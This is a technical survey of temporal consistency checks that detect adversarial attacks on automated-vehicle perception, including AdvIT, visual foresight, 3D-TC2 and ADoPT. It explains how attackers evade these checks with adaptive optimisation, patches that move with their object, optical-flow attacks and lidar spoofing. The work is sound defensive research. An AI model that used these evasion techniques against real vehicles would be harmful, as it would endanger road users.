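# Temporal Consistency Checks for Detecting Attacks on Driving Perception

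## How a driving system turns video into decisions, and where an attacker can interfere

Temporal consistency checks are defences against attacks on the camera-based perception of automated vehicles. A vehicle's camera delivers video, typically 5 to 30 images (frames) per second, and the real world changes little between frames. A parked truck stays where it is, and a stop sign grows smoothly in the image as the vehicle approaches. An attacker can make the vehicle's neural networks err, for instance by putting a specially computed sticker on the sign, but the errors often appear and disappear between frames or imply motion that no real object would show. A consistency check measures how much the system's output differs from what ordinary motion would produce and raises an alarm when the difference is too large.

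How much a temporal consistency check can add depends on the surrounding software, because driving systems already smooth their perception over time for reasons unrelated to attacks.

### One stop sign, from image to brakes

Most attack research assumes a modular system, in which separate components handle perception, tracking, motion prediction, planning and control, each passing its output to the next. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, treats this as the standard design.

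A driving system's object detector is a neural network that processes video one frame at a time and outputs a box, a class and a confidence for each object. Because it handles each frame separately, it can miss an object for a frame and then detect it again, even when nobody is attacking. Researchers call this flicker. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured flicker in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* by filming a stop sign on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. YOLO v3, a popular detector, found the unaltered sign in every frame within 20 metres but in only 80.1% of frames between 20 and 25 metres.

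The tracker turns these separate detections into a track, the sequence of boxes over time that the system attributes to one object. A widely copied design is SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, kept deliberately simple. For each track, SORT stores the box's centre (u, v), its area s, its aspect ratio r, and the rates at which u, v and s change:

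x = [u, v, s, r, u̇, v̇, ṡ]

When a new frame arrives, the tracker moves each stored box forward by one frame at constant velocity. It then computes the IoU (intersection over union, the overlap of two boxes divided by their combined area) between every predicted box and every new detection. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing, picks the assignment with the greatest total overlap, and the tracker rejects pairs whose IoU falls below a minimum. For each remaining pair a Kalman filter corrects the prediction with the new measurement. In its simplest form:

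new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K depends on how noisy the designers expect the detections to be. When K is near 0, the track stays close to its own prediction, and when K is near 1, it jumps to the detected box. The difference in brackets is a residual, and most consistency checks use a similar quantity. A tracker uses it to smooth the track and then discards it. SORT's motion model ignores the camera's own movement, so a sharp turn by the vehicle produces large residuals even without an attack.

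The tracker uses two counts to decide when a track begins and ends. A detection that matches no track starts a tentative one, which the tracker accepts only after the detector finds the object in H consecutive frames. This filters out stray false detections. When an accepted track has no match, the tracker extends it using its predicted motion and deletes it after R consecutive misses. A single match resets the count of misses to zero, as the pseudocode in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) shows.

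The settings vary a lot. *Tracking Pedestrian Heads in Dense Crowd* (2021) lists SORT's defaults. Wang and colleagues took their settings from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, and from a research tracker. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R.

| Tracker or rule | Hits to create a track (H) | Misses to delete it (R) |
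|---|---|---|
| SORT defaults | 3 | 1 |
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 |
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 |
| Research tracker | 4 | 40 |
| 0.2 s and 2 s, at 30 frames per second | 6 | 60 |

Once the sign has a track, the planner computes a speed profile that ends at the stop line, and the controller applies the brakes. Because a car ahead can move, a prediction module also extrapolates its track a few seconds into the future. Any error in the track's velocity produces a larger position error the further ahead the module predicts. Zhang and colleagues point out that prediction can make a false object at medium range look like an imminent collision, and so cause hard braking.

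Braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, so an attacker who wants it to run the stop sign must make sure the sign has no track when the vehicle is that far away. Fooling the detector in only some of the earlier frames is rarely enough. Under one published sticker attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign in six given frames in a row would be 0.096⁶, less than one in a million. The true figure is higher because real misses cluster, since a sticker tends to work at some distances and fail at others. Wang and colleagues fed their measured detection rates into a driving simulator and found that none of the five attacks they tested caused a stop-sign violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, though the attacks fooled the detector in about 45% of frames on average. After they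 redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking, the violation rate rose to around 70%.

A longer R makes hiding even harder. At R = 60, an attack has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames, which Jia and colleagues say requires a success rate above 98% per frame. They attacked the tracker's matching step instead.

Commercial cars seem to store signs for longer than a tracker would. A tracker typically keeps an undetected object for less than 3 seconds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models and concluded that, once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed it. With this storage, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the system could detect it, whereas an attacker who wants to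 create a false sign needs to succeed only once. The researchers tested 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, all aimed at hiding signs, and 28 had no effect. The attackers did not know the cars' internal models, which probably also contributed to the failures.

### Driving systems without a separate tracker

An end-to-end driving policy is a network that maps sensor input directly to a path or to steering and speed commands. At each step, *AutoE2E* (2026), an open-source example from the Autoware Foundation, takes the current images from six cameras, seven earlier sets of images spaced half a second apart, a map, a route and the vehicle's own motion over the last 6.4 seconds. It outputs acceleration and curvature for the next 6.4 seconds. It does not produce a list of tracked objects in between, so a check on such a system has to work on the images, the network's internal features or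 the driving commands.

Multi-frame input is common in these networks but far from universal. *VITAL* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on the NAVSIM driving benchmark. Of the fourteen whose frame counts it gives, eight take a single frame, one takes two and five take four. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows a similar mix among seven public models: UniAD and DMAD use two past frames, Epona uses ten, SSR comes in versions with and without history, and TransFuser, LTF and DiffusionDrive use only the present frame. Past frames can improve driving considerably. SSR's average error over three seconds fell from 3.82 to 2.30 metres when it received them. But none of this training rewards a network for flagging an inconsistency, so there is little reason to expect multi-frame input to work as a defence.

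Modular and end-to-end designs also overlap more than their names suggest, since "end-to-end" often describes how a system was trained. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all train their networks end to end, but Waymo keeps a module that combines camera and lidar data and breaks the scene into individual objects. Checks on objects could use that module's output.

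### Attacks and attackers

A hiding attack makes a real object vanish from the system's output, so the vehicle may run a stop sign or hit a pedestrian. An appearing attack adds a nonexistent object to the output, which will probably cause needless braking. A misclassification attack leaves the object in the output but changes its class. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stops on a highway because its software labels the car in front as a person.

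Attackers can deliver all of these without touching the vehicle's computer. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a pattern that the attacker optimises against a network and then prints as a sticker, shows on a screen mounted on another car, or projects onto a road or wall. Other attackers interfere with the camera by shining light into the lens to create ghost images, using sound waves to disturb the stabiliser, or exploiting the rolling shutter, which reads an image row by row. Man and colleagues leave out attackers who alter the image data inside the vehicle, reasoning that someone with that access could change the driving decisions directly.

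How an attack is delivered affects the evidence available to a temporal check. A printed patch stays fixed while the vehicle's view of it changes constantly, and Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that attackers struggle to get precise, continuous effects when the vehicle or the target is moving. As a result, the effect tends to flicker. A projector gives the attacker more control, and the same survey describes an attack that projects in short bursts to evade anomaly detectors.

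What the attacker knows matters at least as much. A white-box attacker has the design and parameters of the perception networks, but may still be unaware that a check exists. Such an attacker looks for the smallest change to the scene that produces the wrong output. An adaptive attacker also knows the check and solves a harder problem:

minimise the size of the change, subject to (1) the network gives the wrong output, and (2) the check raises no alarm

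A defence can look much better than it is when tested against attackers who are unaware of it, since they don't optimise their attacks to evade it. Having to evade the defence does make an attack harder, and how much harder is perhaps the most useful thing an evaluation can measure.

### Predict, compare, accumulate

Nearly all the checks share one form. Let y(t) be what the system outputs or observes at frame t: an image, a box, a class or a steering command. The check computes a prediction y′(t) and then the residual

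r(t) = d(y′(t), y(t))

where d is some measure of difference. For boxes d might be 1 − IoU, for classes 0 or 1, for steering the difference in angle. One noisy frame should not set off an alarm, so the check accumulates residuals, for instance as an average over a window or as a running sum:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − b)

The allowance b absorbs ordinary error, and the alarm sounds when S(t) exceeds a threshold θ.

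Suppose the box of a car ahead is 100 pixels wide and 80 high and has been drifting right by 4 pixels per frame. If the next detection lies 2 pixels from the predicted position, the IoU is 0.96 and the residual is 0.04. With b = 0.1, the sum stays at zero. If an attack shifts the box 30 pixels from the predicted position, the IoU drops to 0.54 and the residual rises to 0.46. Each such frame adds 0.36 to the sum, so with θ = 1 the alarm is triggered on the third frame.

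If a missing box counts as a residual of 1, two misses in a row bring the sum to 1.8, well past the threshold. YOLO v3 missed the unaltered stop sign in a fifth of frames between 20 and 25 metres, so even if misses were independent, a given pair of neighbouring frames would both fail about 4% of the time. Raising θ reduces these false alarms but delays detection. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the vehicle moves 0.67 metres closer to the sign with each additional frame.

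Temporal consistency checks differ mainly in where their predictions come from. A check that extrapolates from the system's own past output will miss a sticker that has fooled the detector steadily since the sign came into view, because the wrong label matches all the earlier ones. It can also miss a slow enough shift in the output, since the prediction follows it. Other checks predict from independent evidence, such as the object's motion or the vehicle's own speed, so the attacker has to falsify both the output and the evidence in a consistent way. However, that evidence may be poor or absent, and a weak predictor produces large residuals in normal driving.

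### What an error rate counts

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that do. Both rates are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a case.

If a vehicle's camera delivers 20 frames per second and the vehicle tracks 600 objects for 5 seconds each in an hour of city driving, a check that runs on every tracked object in every frame would make 100 decisions per track and 60,000 per hour. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise 60 false alarms in that hour. If these errors are independent, each track has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of at least one. If they instead come in runs of five frames, each on a different track, they affect only 12 tracks, or 2%.

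| Unit | Independent errors | Errors in runs of five |
|---|---|---|
| Per object and frame | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Per track | 9.5% | 2% |
| Tracks with a false alarm, per hour | 57 | 12 |

Converting an error rate per frame into a rate per hour requires knowing how the errors cluster and how many objects the vehicle meets. Converting a rate per track requires only the number of objects. Man and colleagues report a false alarm rate of at most 5% for their check, which gives a verdict on each track. At 600 tracks an hour, a 5% rate would produce 30 false alarms an hour, or one every two minutes. Reducing that to one false alarm in 100 hours would require a rate of 1 in 60,000 tracks.

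Detection rates also look higher when they are counted per attack instead of per frame. If a check flags 40% of attacked frames, independently of one another, it will flag at least one frame in 99.4% of attacks that last ten frames, and an evaluation could truthfully report either number.

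## AdvIT: comparing a frame with one reconstructed by optical flow

A tracker predicts a box's next position from its past positions, but a check can make a richer prediction from the images themselves. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) detects attacked frames this way. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moved between two frames, to rebuild the current frame from an earlier one. It then runs the same network on the real and rebuilt frames and compares the results. Several later attacks and defences still use AdvIT as a point of comparison.

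### Building the pseudo frame

Optical flow is an estimate of how far each pixel moved between two frames. To check the current frame X(t) against an earlier frame X(t−i), AdvIT goes through five steps:

1. A flow network R takes both frames and estimates each pixel's horizontal and vertical movement, (Δu, Δv) = R(X(t−i), X(t)). Xiao and colleagues used FlowNet 2.0, a neural network trained for this task.
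2. AdvIT adds small random noise α to the flow, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. It warps the earlier frame, meaning that it moves the pixels along the noisy flow. The result is a "pseudo frame", an imitation of the current frame made from older pixels.
4. The perception network processes both the current frame and the pseudo frame.
5. AdvIT scores how well the two outputs agree, and a low score marks the current frame as adversarial.

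The check can repeat this with several earlier frames and combine the scores. If an attacker has altered only the current frame, the pseudo frame is built from unaltered pixels, so the network's output on it is usually correct.

The score depends on the task. For semantic segmentation, where a network gives every pixel a class, it is the overlap between the two label maps. For action recognition, where a network names the activity in a clip, Xiao and colleagues turned the class scores for the real frames and for the pseudo frames into two probability distributions, P and P̂, and computed

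D = KL(P‖P̂) + KL(P̂‖P)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Adding both directions makes the measure symmetric.

For object detection, AdvIT takes each box found in the pseudo frame, finds the box in the current frame that overlaps it most, and averages these best IoU values. Suppose the previous frame shows a car and a pedestrian, and the warp places them in the pseudo frame at these pixel coordinates (left, top, right, bottom):

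- car: 104, 100, 204, 180
- pedestrian: 298, 90, 328, 170

Without an attack, the detector finds the car one pixel further right and the pedestrian one pixel lower in the current frame. The table shows the score for this case and for three attacks.

| What the detector reports in the current frame | Car's best IoU | Pedestrian's best IoU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects, no attack | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
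| Pedestrian missing | 0.98 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Both objects and a false second car | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both objects, but the car labelled as a person | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The hiding attack halves the score. The appearing and misclassification attacks leave it unchanged, because the score is averaged only over boxes in the pseudo frame and ignores class. Either attack would therefore go undetected if it left all the other boxes alone. Attacks that change the whole image tend to disturb many boxes at once, which probably explains why this gap did not show up in the tests.

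Step 1 has a more basic weakness. The flow network needs the current frame to estimate movement, so AdvIT checks the suspect frame against a prediction made partly from that same frame.

### The 2019 results

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT mainly against two attacks, DAG and Houdini, which compute faint pixel changes that push the network towards an output the attacker chooses. One segmentation target spelled out "ICCV 2019" across the road scene. The researchers limited the total size of the changes (a "norm bound"), reasoning that larger ones would be easy to see. They computed the DAG and Houdini changes separately for each frame, whereas the attack they used on action recognition optimises the changes over a whole clip and alters only a few of its frames.

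They reported results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that a random attacked frame looks more suspicious to the check than a random benign one, so 50% is guesswork. On segmentation it was 100% in every setting. On object detection it was between 97% and 100% in the main tests, even when the attacker had also altered the earlier frames. It fell when the researchers allowed stronger changes, measured on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255:

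| Earlier frames used | Size 2 | Size 16 | Size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.15% |

Using more previous frames recovers most of the loss. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the loss. One plausible cause is that a stronger perturbation in the suspect frame also distorts the flow.

A check with an AUC near 100% can still raise many false alarms. If it caught every attack and wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign frames, its AUC would be at least 99.9%, which rounds to 100%, but it would still raise dozens of false alarms an hour. Speed is also a problem for driving. AdvIT took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, and a vehicle at 30 mph covers more than 5 metres in 0.4 seconds.

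### The adaptive attack

Xiao and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the check. Let g be the perception network, Y the output the attacker wants, E(t) the change to the current frame, and l a loss that shrinks as the network's output approaches Y. An attacker unaware of AdvIT minimises l(g(X(t) + E(t)), Y). The adaptive attacker has to fool the pseudo frames as well, and minimises

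l(g(X(t) + E(t)), Y) + Σᵢ l(g(warp(R(X(t−i), X(t) + E(t)) + α, X(t−i))), Y)

where the sum runs over the k earlier frames. Because α is random, the attacker averages the second term over 30 noise samples at each step, a technique known as expectation over transformation. FlowNet is differentiable, so the attacker can compute how each pixel change affects the flow and, through it, the pseudo frame.

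Xiao and colleagues found that the detection rate stayed almost the same, and that an attack computed against one flow network transferred poorly to others. This may be because, in the formula, E(t) can affect the pseudo frame only through the flow. The attacker therefore has to fool the network by rearranging the pixels of an earlier image, and random noise disturbs that arrangement.

That problem is hard, but an attacker who controls every frame could solve an easier one. The objective treats the earlier frames as given and optimises the perturbation one frame at a time. The attacker could instead choose the perturbations for all frames together, so that E(t) is E(t−1) moved along with the scene. The pseudo frame would then contain the perturbation too, even if the optical flow were correct.

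### Agreement within a frame and between labels

AdvIT grew out of a check for single images. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), Xiao and five colleagues, most of whom later worked on AdvIT, cut two random, overlapping patches of 512 by 512 pixels from an image, segmented each one separately, and compared the labels in the shared region. A segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to label it, and a perturbation computed for the whole image loses much of its effect when those surroundings change. In one example, the overlap score was 0.70 for the benign image and between 0.05 and 0.09 for attacked versions.

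On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the check had an AUC of 91% to 98% with one pair of patches and 100% with five. With five or more pairs, the AUC stayed at 100% even when an adaptive attacker optimised against random patches as well as the whole image. A rival check blurs the image and compares the two segmentations. Under the same kind of attack, its AUC fell from around 100% to 0% in several settings, so the attacked images looked more consistent than the benign ones. The two checks probably differ because the attacker can plan for a known blur but cannot know which patches the defender will draw. AdvIT's random noise is also unpredictable, but it varies the input much less than the choice of patches does.

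A cheaper alternative is to compare only labels. Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, classified each frame of a clip separately and counted the frames whose label differs from the labels of both neighbours. Dividing by the number of frames T gives an "exception index":

e = (1/T) × Σₙ [f(n−1) ≠ f(n) and f(n+1) ≠ f(n)]

Here f(n) is the label of frame n, and the bracket is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A video counts as clean if its index is below 0.175, as under a "sparse" attack on a few frames if the index is at least 0.175 but below 0.3, and as under a "dense" attack on all frames if it is 0.3 or more. Rebuilding the attacked frames from clean neighbours then raised one classifier's accuracy under the sparse attack from 31% to 64%.

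The detection step was weak. On UCF-101, a set of short clips of human activities, it detected 88% of attacked videos at a threshold of 0.175, and 68% of its alarms were correct. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked videos, it raised a false alarm on about 41% of the clean ones. The paper describes a mix of 500 clean and 1,000 attacked videos, but that mix cannot be right for all the published figures, because at the lowest threshold they would imply more alarms than videos.

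The index is also poorly suited to driving. It counts the label sequence "car, person, car" as an exception but not "car, person, person, car", so an attack that holds the same wrong label for two or more frames does not raise it. Ordinary flicker raises it every time.

A later method for driving compares the detector's whole output instead of a single label. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) takes all 25,200 candidate boxes that the detector YOLOv5s produces for a frame and computes their mean squared difference from its output half a second earlier. On dashcam video, the difference averaged 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 when a patch had entered the second one. When the method detects an attack, it finds the pixels that caused the difference and masks them.

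Mu pasted moving patches into 100 videos and kept the unaltered originals for comparison. The check flagged 95% of frames with large patches but only 52% of frames with smaller ones. The published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged roughly a fifth of clean frames. This is surely partly because the method doesn't correct for motion. At 30 mph the vehicle moves almost 7 metres in half a second, so the boxes change even without an attack. Mu argues that false alarms do little harm because the masking step often finds nothing to remove, and the detector's accuracy on clean video did drop only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44 on a standard score. The same false alarm rate would be unusable for a check that stops the car. The method also assumes that the first half second of video is clean.

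### A patch that moves with its object

All of AdvIT's tests used faint perturbations within a norm bound. Man and colleagues object that a physical attacker has no reason to stay within that bound, because no human inspects the frames, and that an adversarial patch keeps the flow consistent between frames. They base these objections on AdvIT's design and did not test AdvIT in their own comparison.

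The argument is strong, and the toy example illustrates it. If the pedestrian wears a printed pattern that hides them from the detector, the pattern moves exactly as the pedestrian does. The flow network estimates that movement correctly, so the warp puts the pattern in the same place in the pseudo frame as in the current frame. The detector misses the pedestrian in both frames, which leaves only the car's box to compare, and the score is 0.98.

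The noise in step 2 is unlikely to make the check work against physical patches. Designers optimise these patches over many random positions and sizes so that they work as the vehicle approaches, and a pattern that survives such changes should also survive a slightly noisy warp. The detector's outputs on the two frames may disagree at the distance where a patch starts to work, when the detector alternates between finding the object and missing it, but detectors also do this with unaltered objects.

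*AdvSerial* (2026) supports the general point, though it did not test AdvIT. It used a physical pattern to attack roadside pedestrian detection by Sparse4D-v3, a detector that merges information over time. The merging filtered out earlier attacks whose effect varied from frame to frame, but a pattern with a steady effect kept the detector from registering the pedestrian in the first place. Attackers with access to the video can get a similarly steady effect digitally, for instance by covering an object with background from earlier frames, as in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026).

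To detect a steady attack, a defender needs a check that the attack doesn't already pass. One option is to compare the results of two different tasks on the same frame. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a road test in which a vehicle approached a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a segmentation network still found it, and the mismatch exposed the attack. The attackers had optimised the sign against the detector alone, so the test doesn't show whether the check would catch a sign designed to fool both networks.

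### Later comparisons with AdvIT

Attackers can also build flow consistency into a digital attack. *StyleFool* (2022) changes the visual style of a whole video, such as its colours and textures, until a classifier gives the wrong answer. While restyling, it minimises

L = (1/HWC) × O(t+1) × ‖x(t+1) − W(x(t))‖²

where W warps the restyled frame x(t) along the flow computed from the original video, O masks out regions that were hidden in the previous frame, and HWC is the number of pixel values in a frame. This is close to AdvIT's own prediction step. The attack's designers included the term to keep consecutive frames consistent, and they argue that this also lets the attack bypass defences based on temporal consistency, such as AdvIT. StyleFool succeeded against two video classifiers in every trial, within a limit of 300,000 queries. However, the warping term governs only the restyling. A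 second stage then adds small changes to push the video over the decision boundary, without any such term, so the finished attack inherits its consistency from the first stage and nothing enforces it later.

*PAT* (Thakur and Li, 2022) lists an AUC of 97% for AdvIT on UCF-101 against a sparse attack, and 97.6% for its own method, which uses no optical flow. That method averages the previous and next frames, subtracts the current one, and passes the difference to a small network trained to detect noise. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the table probably collects published figures instead of retesting the methods. AdvIT has no entry for the dense attack, and the 77% listed for Jia, Wei and Cao matches the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) in their own paper. The subtraction makes perturbations visible by cancelling a still background, but the background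 is rarely still when filmed from a moving vehicle.

### Attacks on the flow estimator

AdvIT also fails if the flow is wrong, and researchers have found several ways to make it wrong. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, passed gradients through a differentiable flow algorithm, as AdvIT's adaptive attacker does, and often fooled the classifier that used the flow by changing only one frame. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, computed a patch that makes a flow network estimate motion in the opposite direction. They had no true flow for natural video, so they used the network's estimate on the clean frames as the reference and minimised the cosine of the angle between it and the estimate with the patch present.

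Their patch also worked when they printed it and held it in front of a camera. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, Talker and colleagues, 2022) reports that it was most effective against encoder-decoder networks, such as FlowNet 2.0, and less effective against networks that estimate flow at several image scales in turn. But Koren and colleagues fooled five networks that extract features at several scales, using digital perturbations rather than a patch, so changing the flow network offers limited protection.

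Their attack is also harder to notice. Earlier attacks on flow tended to scramble the estimate over the whole image. Koren and colleagues chose a target, such as the car ahead, and maximised

l = (mean change in flow on the target) − a × (mean change in flow elsewhere)

The weight a sets how much the attacker prioritizes leaving the rest of the flow unchanged. When the perturbation could cover the whole image, adding the second term strengthened the effect on vehicles by 60% on average across the five networks and reduced unwanted change elsewhere by 60%.

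Koren and colleagues then fed the corrupted flow to a system that estimates time to collision, and compared the resulting error with the scores from three detection methods. One method was the warping error, which warps one frame onto the other with the estimated flow and measures how much the pixels differ. For the same detection score, the consistent attack had up to three times the impact on estimated time to collision. They did not test AdvIT, which makes a similar comparison on the network's outputs instead of on pixels.

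If wrong flow garbles AdvIT's pseudo frame, the outputs disagree and AdvIT raises an alarm, so a patch aimed at the flow network could trigger false alarms for as long as it stays in view. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs finer control. For example, the flow could pull road pixels over the pedestrian in the pseudo frame while the attacker hides the pedestrian in the current frame by other means. The 2019 adaptive attack rarely found such solutions, but it was limited to small perturbations, and a large patch gives the attacker much more freedom. Predicting the current frame from earlier frames alone would at least keep the suspect frame out of the prediction.

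Another response is to repair the flow. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) searches for a counter-perturbation that reduces the warping error and makes the frames consistent again, which also corrects many of the classifier's errors. This needs no labelled data, but like AdvIT, it assumes that an attack leaves the motion inconsistent.

Defenders could also try to remove patches before estimating the flow. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two such methods, ILP and LGS, on a wide selection of flow networks, with attackers who knew about the defence. Both methods made the flow worse on benign scenes and made every network except FlowNetC less robust to patch attacks.

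## Predicting the next observation and measuring the error

AdvIT needs the suspect frame to estimate optical flow, which gives an attacker some influence over the prediction. A predictor that uses only earlier frames avoids this. Researchers tried such predictors on video games two years before AdvIT, and later work has applied them to detected objects, lidar points and the internal states of large driving models.

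### Visual foresight

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, wanted to protect policies, meaning networks that choose an agent's actions directly from images. They trained a second network G to predict the current frame from the last m frames and the actions the agent took in them:

x̂(t) = G(x(t−m), …, x(t−1), a(t−m), …, a(t−1))

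The actions matter because the agent's own movement changes the next image, just as a car's steering shifts the whole camera view. The policy π then processes both the predicted frame and the observed one, and the check raises an alarm when

D = ‖π(x̂(t)) − π(x(t))‖₁ > H

where π(x) lists the probability of each action, D adds up the absolute differences, and H is a threshold. Suppose a driving policy gives "brake", "hold speed" and "accelerate" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the predicted frame, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on the observed one. D is then 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. Because the check compares actions, a blurry prediction does no harm as long as it leads to the same decision. After an alarm the agent can act on the predicted frame and keep going.

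Lin and colleagues tested this on five Atari games, training the predictor on a million frames per game. They attacked half of the time steps, changing each pixel by less than one grey level out of 256, and counted only the attacks that changed the agent's action. They reported precision-recall curves rather than a single detection rate. Across the five games, the method did better overall than three detectors designed for single images. Agents that fell back on the predicted frames kept good scores even when a large share of steps were attacked.

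Atari games are close to ideal for this method because their rules are fixed and the next frame is nearly certain. In Pong, less accurate predictors made worse detectors. Lin and colleagues said that extending the method to unconstrained physical settings would not be trivial.

Their attackers also knew nothing about the check. The predictor's input may contain attacked frames, but the researchers argued that this matters little because the perturbations target the policy and barely disturb the predictor. An attacker who knew about the check could start m frames early to corrupt the prediction, but attacking more frames would make the attack easier to spot.

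A later reimplementation suggests that this was too optimistic. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) tested visual foresight in Pong against five attacks. Scores range from −21 (a total loss) to 21 (a perfect win), and perturbation sizes are relative to pixel values between 0 and 1.

| How the attacker computes the perturbation | Size 0.01, no defence | Size 0.01, with foresight | Size 0.05, with foresight |
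|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh for every input | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| From the start of each game, then reused | −20.0 | −19.7 | −20.0 |
| In advance, averaged over recorded play | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| In advance, different for each of the four input frames | −21.0 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| In advance, identical in every frame | −19.8 | 0.4 | −14.1 |

Visual foresight recovered the full score only against the attack that changes at every step. The other attacks reuse a fixed pattern, which the agent stores in memory with the frames, so the predictor receives it too. This probably explains part of the difference but can't explain all of it, because the pattern that is identical in every frame should then have done the most damage, and at size 0.01 it did not. The study's explanation is the predictor's accuracy and the choice of threshold.

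### Predicting objects and points

Predicting a whole street image is hard, and a driving system mostly needs to know where the objects will be. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) introduces 3D-TC2, which predicts where objects will be in lidar data. Lidar sensors measure distances with laser pulses and return a cloud of 3D points. An attacker can fire pulses at the sensor to create up to 200 false points, enough to make a detector report a nonexistent car a few metres ahead.

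3D-TC2 works in three steps:

1. A network called MotionNet takes earlier lidar scans, 20 by default, and predicts a map of the current moment seen from above. Each grid cell gets a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or background.
2. An ordinary object detector processes the current scan, and the check lays its boxes over the map.
3. If the most common class under a box differs from the detector's label, the check flags the object.

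A fake car that appears between one scan and the next lies on cells that MotionNet predicted as background. The researchers injected one fake object into each of 362 scans from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and always left the preceding scans clean. The check caught about 98% of the fake cars that fooled the detector, but only 47% to 57% of the fake pedestrians. It processed 41 scans per second.

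The detection rate for cyclists was 95% with one detector and 46% with another, but neither rate is very informative because the rule would probably flag most real cyclists as well. In normal scans, cells predicted as "bike" filled less than a tenth of the boxes around real cyclists.

Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) found in *ADoPT* that 3D-TC2 flagged about a fifth of benign scans. Their own check needs no object detector. It estimates how each point moved over the last ten scans, moves the old points to their estimated current positions, and merges them with the new scan. It then groups nearby points into clusters and deletes every cluster that contains at least one old point. Any remaining cluster contains only new points, which means that something has suddenly appeared.

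| Check | Benign scans flagged | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2, PointPillars detector | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2, SECOND detector | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

These figures are for dense attacks of up to 200 points. Against sparse attacks of up to 64 points, ADoPT caught 85.4% of fake cars and flagged 9.3% of benign scans. At ten scans per second, even the 4.5% rate would mean about 1,600 flagged scans an hour.

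Performance in practice may well be worse. Cho and colleagues picked separate clustering thresholds for dense and sparse attacks, apparently using the same data they report results on. A defender would not know which attack to expect. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds per check, while a coarser version took 0.7 seconds and kept roughly 87% of the accuracy.

The same logic applies to cameras because it only requires a prediction and an observation in the same coordinates. Camera systems also output boxes or an overhead map, and a false object suddenly created by a projector has no history in those outputs either. The attacks are less comparable. Both lidar studies injected a fake object into a single scan, which gives the check an abrupt change to detect, while a printed patch can stay in view for the whole approach.

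### Driving world models as anomaly detectors

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, often depending on the vehicle's actions. It is a far more capable version of the predictor in visual foresight. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) surveys how its components could serve as anomaly detectors. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested several such detectors on unusual scenes, sensor noise and mechanical faults, but none of the tests described below included an adversarial attack. *The Role of World Models in Shaping Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists using these models to locate adversarial patches as a future research direction.

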